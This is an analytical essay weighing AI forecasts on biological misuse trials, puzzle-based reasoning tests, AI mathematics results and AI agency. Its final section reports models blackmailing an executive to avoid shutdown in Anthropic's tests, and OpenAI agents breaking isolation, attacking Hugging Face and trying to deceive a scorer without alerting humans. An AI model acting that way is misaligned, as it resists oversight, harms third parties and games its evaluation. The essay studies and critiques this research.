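Companies could once argue more simply that a model was unlikely to be much help because it knew less than a biologist. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument stopped working in 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Trials with people take longer than quizzes, and companies launched four new leading models during one eight-week trial. METR therefore argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

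A company that acts because it cannot rule out a danger will sometimes restrict a harmless model, which will then refuse legitimate questions from scientists. That seems acceptable when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it means the safeguards of May 2025 do not prove that Amodei's forecast came true.

OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It classified the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its published safety rules on which abilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

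There was little evidence from trials with people at the time. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only Anthropic, out of seven AI companies, as having run such a trial, though OpenAI had also run its GPT-4 study. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether the companies' tests measured the ability to develop a weapon.

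### Novices in the laboratory

In laboratory trials, people do the work instead of describing it. Anthropic ran a small trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic tasks. Claude made no visible difference, because people with only the internet also did surprisingly well. Anthropic found this partly worrying, because it suggested that inexperience in the laboratory might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed.

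At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common and safe procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, report that three people in the AI group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the other group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

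The largest trial ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI in biology. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with little biology experience, spent eight weeks on tasks chosen to represent those involved in rebuilding a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks.

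Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known, and reported the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
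| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit, but not the fivefold uplift that Anthropic treated as significant additional risk in its planning trial.

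### Why better plans may not mean better results

Models of the same generation greatly helped novices on written and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores.

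Both findings can be right. Suppose a project requires a sound plan and correct practical work, and that AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 30% to 60% but leaves the chance of doing the practical work correctly at 10%. AI would then double the success rate on a written test, and the overall chance of success in the laboratory would rise from 3% to 6%. In two groups of 77 people, that would be about two successes without AI and five with it, a difference that luck could easily produce or hide.

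Practical work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. When the Los Alamos researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, it repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment did not have. A grader would probably not notice such a mistake in a written plan, but it stops a novice in the lab. At Active Site, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy result looks like.

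Novices also don't always know how to use AI. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often did better than novices using the same models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what was wrong. People may get better at this, so METR warns that a trial can understate what a model would contribute in the real world.

The transcripts from Active Site suggest that poor advice was also a large part of the problem. In one task, participants had to choose components and a method at a computer before the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked these participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that many had requested extra components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices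 that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

Among those 29, the success rate at the practical stage was 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose well may also have been better at practical work. But it weakens the argument that novices failed mainly for lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

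Their colleagues Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. That may be true, but in Active Site's trial, more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, with or without AI. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

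### The attack that has not happened

Nobody has publicly linked a large biological attack to help from AI. This does not refute Amodei's prediction, because he predicted a capability rather than attacks by 2026, and people can have a capability for years without using it.

The absence of an attack is also weak evidence about the danger itself, because such events are rare. Forecasters in the Active Site survey gave a median chance of 0.3% that there would be a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including from a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. If AI raised the annual chance from 0.3% to 0.7%, the probability of ten years without such an outbreak would fall from about 97% to 93%. Ten such years would therefore favour the view that AI added no danger by only 1.04 to 1.

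Safeguards make the warning even harder to judge. If a company restricts its models because of a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 raised the same problem with lower stakes. Amodei can fairly invoke his condition about guardrails because he stated it from the start, but he cannot also credit the guardrails for every year without an attack.

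Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic said it had blocked on Claude. The users were scientists, unlike the novices in the trials, and blocking a conversation doesn't show that an attack was prevented. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% of them used Opus 4, though, so the result is better evidence about ordinary safeguards in 2025 than about Anthropic's stricter ones.

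Safeguards probably explain only a small part of the absence of attacks. The stricter ones began in May 2025, so they cannot explain why there were no attacks before then. Amodei warned that attackers could adapt downloadable models, which a company's filters do not cover. Few people want to cause a pandemic, and most of those who do would find the practical work very difficult.

Researchers can keep the public product's filters from affecting the result by testing models with the safeguards switched off, as both Anthropic and Active Site did. By this measure, the models available at the start of Amodei's period had not filled in all the missing pieces for novices. The picture at the end of the period is less clear, because the models of mid-2026 were much better and Rodriguez and colleagues were still awaiting trials of more advanced models that November. Amodei forecast only a "substantial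 risk", so one negative result would be evidence against his forecast but would not refute it.

### Whether anyone changed the test

In early 2024, skeptics could cite RAND's planning study as evidence that AI added no danger. A year later, they could dismiss Anthropic's planning trial on the grounds that planning a weapon is different from making one. Anyone who did both changed their standard of evidence once the results no longer supported their view.

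The critics named here did not move the goalposts. Walsh wrote in March 2024 that RAND might have overstated its conclusion because it had tested only planning, so his objection was to a result that favoured the skeptics. Ho and Berg raised their doubts eight months before Active Site reported its results, when nobody could know which side a large laboratory trial would support. Asking for laboratory evidence was also reasonable, since tests of planning and tests of practical work turned out to give different results.

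Anthropic also has a fairly good record on this. It acknowledged that written trials were "imperfect proxies" for a real attack and helped pay for the laboratory trial that later produced less alarming results. It did lower the standard of proof between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it forecast models that could supply every missing piece, while by 2025 its rule was to take precautions if it could not rule out that a model would help. But it did not present the precautions as proof that the forecast was right.

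Some people who had been worried changed their minds after seeing the laboratory results. METR, one of whose researchers worked on the trial, wrote that the current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, which makes sense because the trial measured just one step toward an outbreak.

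Rodriguez and colleagues offered their explanation after the disappointing result, so it could be an excuse. But it can be tested, because if bad advice held the novices back, better models should help them more. The forecasters expected only a little more help, with 7% of the AI group succeeding in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They also said in advance that if 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and METR wants researchers to run one about every six months.

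## "The Illusion of Thinking" and the dispute over real reasoning

In the biology trials, AI helped novices write plans much more than it helped them do the practical work. The gap between planning and execution also became central to an argument about whether AI models can reason at all. The argument began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by six Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It reported that reasoning models solved small versions of some classic puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles grew larger.

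The team chose puzzles over mathematics contests because contest questions and answers may have appeared in the models' training data. Results on the AIME, an American school contest, hinted at this. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, so the newer questions were probably easier, yet the models did worse on them. Researchers can make a puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and a program can check every move.

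### Four puzzles and a collapse

| Puzzle | Task | Made harder with more | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make red and blue checkers in a row change places, using one empty space | Checkers | (n + 1)² − 1, with n of each colour |
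| River Crossing | Row actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with a rival agent unless their own agent is there | Actor–agent pairs | Grows roughly in step with the pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Blocks | Grows roughly in step with the blocks |

The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one more. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

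The researchers mainly compared pairs of closely related models, one that writes out its reasoning and one that doesn't. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, or word fragments.

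The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. It collapsed much earlier on Checker Jumping, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and on River Crossing, at three pairs (11 moves).

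Two other results surprised the researchers. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

The result with the algorithm means more for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. For Hanoi, the researchers gave the models the complete solution method, so the models only had to follow it. For Checker Jumping, they gave the models a search procedure that tries every legal move and backs up after a dead end, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search.

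"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". It acknowledges that puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning, but it does not say what later result would show that no such barriers existed.

### Marcus and the eight-disk tower

Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, called the paper "pretty devastating" to large language models. He saw in it an argument he had been making since 1998, that neural networks cope with problems like those in their training data but tend to break down on others. In his Guardian column, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he gave the example of a model he had trained to solve a basic equation using only even numbers. It could handle even numbers it had not seen before but failed when the answer was odd.

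Marcus thought the Tower of Hanoi results showed the same fault. Claude solved the puzzle with seven disks less than 80% of the time and almost never with eight, although Herbert Simon had solved it with AI in 1957. Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study, told Marcus that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent". Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

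He also conceded that many people get eight disks wrong too, which weakens the argument. He answered that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, so AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's precision. That is a sensible goal for AGI, but it doesn't support the claim that the models cannot reason. People who fail at eight disks can still reason, so the same failure doesn't by itself show that a machine can't.

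In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accused the other side of moving the goalposts. He described a "bait and switch" in which they first promised AGI that would revolutionise the world, then asked for credit because people make mistakes too. He named nobody who had said both things, so readers can't check whether any individual changed position.

### Output limits and small errors

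Many defenders argued that the models had run out of room to write. The best-known version of this reply is Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen counted about ten tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% |
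|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The token limit rules out a full list of moves for 15 disks, which would take five times as many tokens as the models had. But as Marcus pointed out, it cannot explain the collapse at eight disks. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models copy out the whole growing list at every step, but readers objected that they don't.

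Lawsen acknowledged the error in a corrected version but kept his conclusion, now arguing that models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. He quoted one that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long". The programmer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, saw something similar in his own tests, where models decided early on that hundreds of steps were too many and refused to start.

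This would explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, but it doesn't fit where the models went wrong in Apple's tests. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished, but it wouldn't cause a wrong move partway through.

Small errors explain more of the drop in scores. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but only an 8% chance with eight, because the longer solution gives it more chances to make an error. A steep fall in the score therefore need not mean that the model is working any differently.

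Even so, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. If it were, Claude would make its first mistake at about the same move with 12 disks as with ten, but it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before the fiftieth with 12. The point of collapse can also depend on a technical setting. When the researchers removed the randomness from R1's output, it collapsed on Blocks World at four blocks instead of 30.

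### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's objection about River Crossing was stronger. When the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross without breaking the rules. Apple had given the models such puzzles and counted the unsolved ones as failures.

According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that he had written his comment as a joke and never meant it as a genuine rebuttal. Marcus emphasized this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and called people who still circulated the comment "pathetic". But the comment was right that six pairs can't cross in a boat for three, whether or not Lawsen was joking.

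Apple's revised paper leaves out River Crossing with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. The researchers disclosed both changes in an appendix that answers their critics, but they were less candid about why they cut the larger River Crossing puzzles. They wrote that at six pairs "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably", when in fact those puzzles had no solution. They added, correctly, that the models they tested had mostly failed by three pairs.

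Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it only solvable river crossings. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably took 100 pairs across. It struggled most with five pairs in a boat for three, the largest group that can cross in a boat of that size.

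Getting a hundred pairs across is easier than it sounds. If two pairs row over and one pair rows back repeatedly, every actor always has their own agent nearby, and everyone is across after 197 trips. Still, a model that lists nearly 200 correct moves can clearly carry out a long, simple procedure.

The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and it still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. The exact threshold is uncertain because they ran only ten attempts at each size, but this is good evidence that output length did not cause the collapse.

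### Errors that voting can and cannot fix

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argued that the models fail at execution, meaning carrying out the steps of a plan they already have. To test execution alone, they used a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word after another, and the model had to keep a running total of the numbers. Even so, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

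The models also became more likely to make errors once the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. By comparison, the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks takes 2,047 moves, although adding numbers and moving disks may not be equally hard.

If the slips are random, repeating each step and taking a vote should correct them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and used a fresh call to a model for each one. They asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The wrong answer then has about a 1 in 970,000 chance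 of winning if the required lead is three votes, and 1 in 96 million if it is four. With a lead of four, the whole puzzle would come out right about 99% of the time.

Their system finished the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models with no special training in reasoning. The researchers' program divided up the work and counted the votes, so the result shows that people can build a reliable system out of unreliable models, but not that one model can do the job unaided.

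In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models the best strategy for each puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and evenly spread, so voting corrected them. On Checker Jumping, the models did well on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few, and voting could not correct those. This happened to GPT-5.2, running at a low reasoning setting, with 15 checkers of each colour.

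Voting makes errors on such a step more likely. If a model gets the step right 40% of the time, again with a single wrong alternative, it has about a 23% chance of choosing correctly when an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, and 2% when it needs a ten-vote lead. Pushkin and Abbé had more success when they asked the model to look eight moves ahead, which raised the largest puzzle that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve from 11 checkers of each colour (143 moves) to 13 (195 moves).

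These repeated failures at the same steps are the best evidence that part of Apple's finding still holds after the corrections. A person who had mastered the strategy might lose their place at any point, but would not make the same mistake at the same point in most attempts. Different models also failed at different steps, so the difficulty comes more from what each model has learned than from the puzzle. However, the failures came after many more moves than in 2025, when models without the strategy collapsed at 24 moves.

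### Four meanings of "reasoning"

For Sinha and colleagues, the puzzles revealed a failure of execution and not of reasoning. Apple's researchers count execution as part of reasoning, so this disagreement is partly about a word. People in the dispute use it in at least four senses:

- **Correct answers.** The system solves problems that people need reasoning to solve.
- **A reliable general procedure.** It applies a method correctly however large the problem is.
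- **Faithful written steps.** The steps it writes out reflect how it really reached the answer.
- **Transfer.** It can handle problems unlike those it learned from.

A pupil who works out that 23 times 17 is 391 has reasoned in the first sense. The second sense requires that they can multiply any two numbers. The third requires that they didn't copy the answer and invent the working afterwards, and the fourth requires that they can also handle a kind of problem nobody has taught them.

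| Skeptic | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Transfer (since 1998); correct answers to everyday questions (2020); a reliable procedure (2024) | A reliable procedure and transfer; robustness (2026) |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Faithful written steps | A reliable procedure |
| Apple's researchers | A reliable procedure | A reliable procedure and transfer |
| François Chollet | Transfer to new grid puzzles | Transfer to new games |

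Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had argued that the steps models write don't always match what they actually do. In June 2025 he told Marcus that models do not reliably learn any single algorithm, but that this was "not a complete deal killer on their use". Many of Apple's researchers had also worked on a 2024 paper about school arithmetic. Marcus's *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* quoted its finding that changing the names in the questions could alter results by about 10%.

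None of these skeptics invented a new sense of "reasoning" to avoid accepting a result. Marcus has used the most senses, which makes his position hard to test, since a model that satisfies one may fail another. His trick questions for GPT-3 tested whether it gave correct answers, and later models did. By the time of Apple's paper he was asking for reliability, as he had before. His argument would be easier to follow if he said each time which sense he meant and which ones he now considered settled.

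These senses also explain a dispute about computer code. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk tower, and in a small number of trials nearly all succeeded. He took this as proof that they understood the method. Marcus called the result a victory for combining neural networks with symbols, and compared the models to a student who uses software in a mathematics exam. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so a model could write one from memory. A working program is therefore weak evidence about whether a model understands the method, as is a slip at move 40.

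Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT give it a code interpreter and internet access. He is right if the question is what AI can do in the world. Apple's researchers were asking what the model does unaided, which is a legitimate question, but we can learn little from the answer about how close AI systems are to AGI.

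### The mathematics of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a month after Apple's paper, AI reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters had thought very unlikely. School pupils at the Olympiad write full proofs for six problems. The problems are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but the people who set them already know the solutions.

The following year, AI solved problems that nobody had solved before. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions or can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. A computer checked the proof. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

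On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude. Alpöge had guided the approach, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Williams thinks it may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

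Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of it happening by December 2027 at 7%. He names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

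Marcus was wrong about the mathematics, as became clear within about 14 months. Todd doesn't quote Schmidt's forecast, so if Schmidt also predicted other breakthroughs, Marcus may still be right about those. Most experts shared his doubts but expressed them less absolutely. Someone whose median date is 2054 can still see a small chance of success by 2026, whereas "pure fantasy" implies almost no chance.

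### What the proofs refute

The results most clearly refute a software engineer's description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems", which Marcus quoted with approval in June 2025. The Olympiad results did not quite refute it, because the setters had already solved those problems, but the results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis did. Marcus's own wording was softer. He wrote that the models were great on familiar problems and "suspect" on anything else, which allows for some success on unfamiliar ones.

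In the same post, Marcus cited LiveCodeBench Pro, a test where AI scored zero on the hard programming problems. That score fairly described the models of the time but was a poor guide to progress over the next six months. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% on the test by the end of 2025, though the two figures may not cover the same questions.

The claim that models are unreliable at following a procedure held up better, because an AI can find a proof without being reliable. Suppose an AI finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts and a checker such as Lean rejects the others. After 500 attempts it has a 99% chance of having found one, but an AI with the same success rate on Apple's puzzles would score 1%. Marcus had warned that nobody could drop a model into a complex problem and expect it to work reliably. His warning still applies, but it matters much less when a program can check the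 work.

Marcus also asked why anyone would expect a model that fails at the Tower of Hanoi to get military strategy or molecular biology right. His question assumes that a system must master long, simple tasks before it can do difficult ones, and AI's results in mathematics undermine that assumption. Six months after Pushkin and Abbé reported that GPT-5.2 got stuck on checkers, another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The comparison is loose because the models were different, but AI's weaknesses at routine execution did not keep it from doing original mathematics.

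Kambhampati's point about written steps also holds, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how its author found it. Lean can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, but it cannot show whether the notes a model wrote along the way describe how it found the proof. Researchers would have to examine the model itself to determine that.

Marcus might reply that Lean is a symbolic system, and that the proofs therefore support the hybrid of networks and symbols he has long recommended. That would not be moving the goalposts, because he said the same about code in June 2025. But he would still have to admit that he was wrong to dismiss Schmidt's forecast, unless the forecast required a language model to work without such tools.

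Transfer is the hardest claim to settle. The Riemann hypothesis had no known proof, so Claude went beyond the answers in its training data. A skeptic can still say that its methods were close to ones it had learned. Without a measure of closeness, anyone can call a problem familiar if the model solves it and unfamiliar if it fails. Marcus's experiment with even numbers avoided this difficulty because he knew exactly what the model had seen. Researchers could do something similar with a large model by keeping one branch of mathematics out of its training and then testing it on problems from that branch.

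## Blackmail tests, break-ins and the dispute over real agency

Someone can accept that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and still deny that it has agency, the capacity to pursue goals through its own actions. People disagree about what agency requires, and skeptics have given several reasons for denying that AI has it.

In March 2021 Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They meant that it strings together pieces of its training text according to how likely the pieces are to follow one another, without reference to meaning. In January 2026 Bender similarly classed large language models, along with picture and video generators, as "synthetic media generating machines".

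Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in September 2019 that because AI never had to evolve, it has no survival instinct and no resulting urge to dominate anyone.

In November 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in Nature thinking of chatbots as playing characters. On this view, a chatbot that says it fears being switched off is imitating the people and fictional robots who say such things in its training text. Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a chatbot playing a character can still do real harm, for example by tricking someone into sending it money.

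A chess player may say that a program wants to control the centre, meaning only that its moves keep doing so. In this sense, a system has a goal if it keeps steering towards the same result and finds another route when someone blocks the first. Observers can check that from outside, but they can't check whether the system understands or wants anything. Even an elaborate break-in would therefore not affect the parrot argument's claim about meaning. It could more easily count against LeCun and Zador's argument, because they drew a conclusion about how machines would behave.

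### The blackmail experiment

In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described a test in which Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the finding that Claude would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer".

Anthropic published a larger experiment that June, with 16 models from several companies. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a version in which Claude read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. Claude threatened to tell his wife and his superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown. In Anthropic's main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of test runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%,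 and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. Anthropic found that either a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans was enough on its own to trigger blackmail.

Those rates come from one fictional scenario, which the researchers wrote to leave the model few alternatives. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The company also said it knew of no such case in real use. A rate of 96% therefore shows that the models were capable of blackmail and would choose it under those conditions, but it is almost no evidence of how often an AI assistant in a real office would do so.

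In another version, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real before acting. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the attempts where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Risk advocates can argue that tests therefore understate the danger, since a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. But the comparison does not show that believing the story caused the blackmail. A model playing a desperate character may also write that the scene is real because the character would say so.

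### The lesson of the talking apes

A month later, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the best-known critique of such experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

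A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for him in the African jungle. He also recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange. Terrace published his negative results, and the funding for such research disappeared.

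Summerfield and colleagues thought that studies of scheming relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked a control condition and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also objected to using words such as "pretending" for systems that can take on any number of characters. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test for robots. A researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for GPT-4, which could not browse the web itself.

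They propose a good control for the experiments in which a model resists being shut down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts as it does between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering comes from contradictory instructions and isn't evidence of a will to survive. The control would be less useful for judging safety, because a confused model can still disable its off switch.

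The researchers also compared a model to an actor. An actor can convincingly play a gangster who betrays his friends, but we can't learn from the performance how the actor behaves outside the theatre. They objected to the blackmail study because nobody knew whether a model would do the same in a less contrived situation. They did not say that AI scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

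### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, the "flag". ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

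The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

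Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. When the investigators had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not read the records of the agents' work, so an agent could have got full marks by handing in the flag.

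The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

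Many agents also hurt their own chances of success in order to help the group. Some tried experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, after other agents pressed them to do so for the benefit of hundreds. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, and an agent may have taken its neighbours' messages as instructions, so what looks like altruism may have had other causes.

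If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of them. Most agents never found the message board, however, so this low figure is no evidence that they would have refused. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. But the agents read one another's messages and followed one another's lead, so their participation is much weaker evidence of how common such misconduct is than 700 independent decisions would be.

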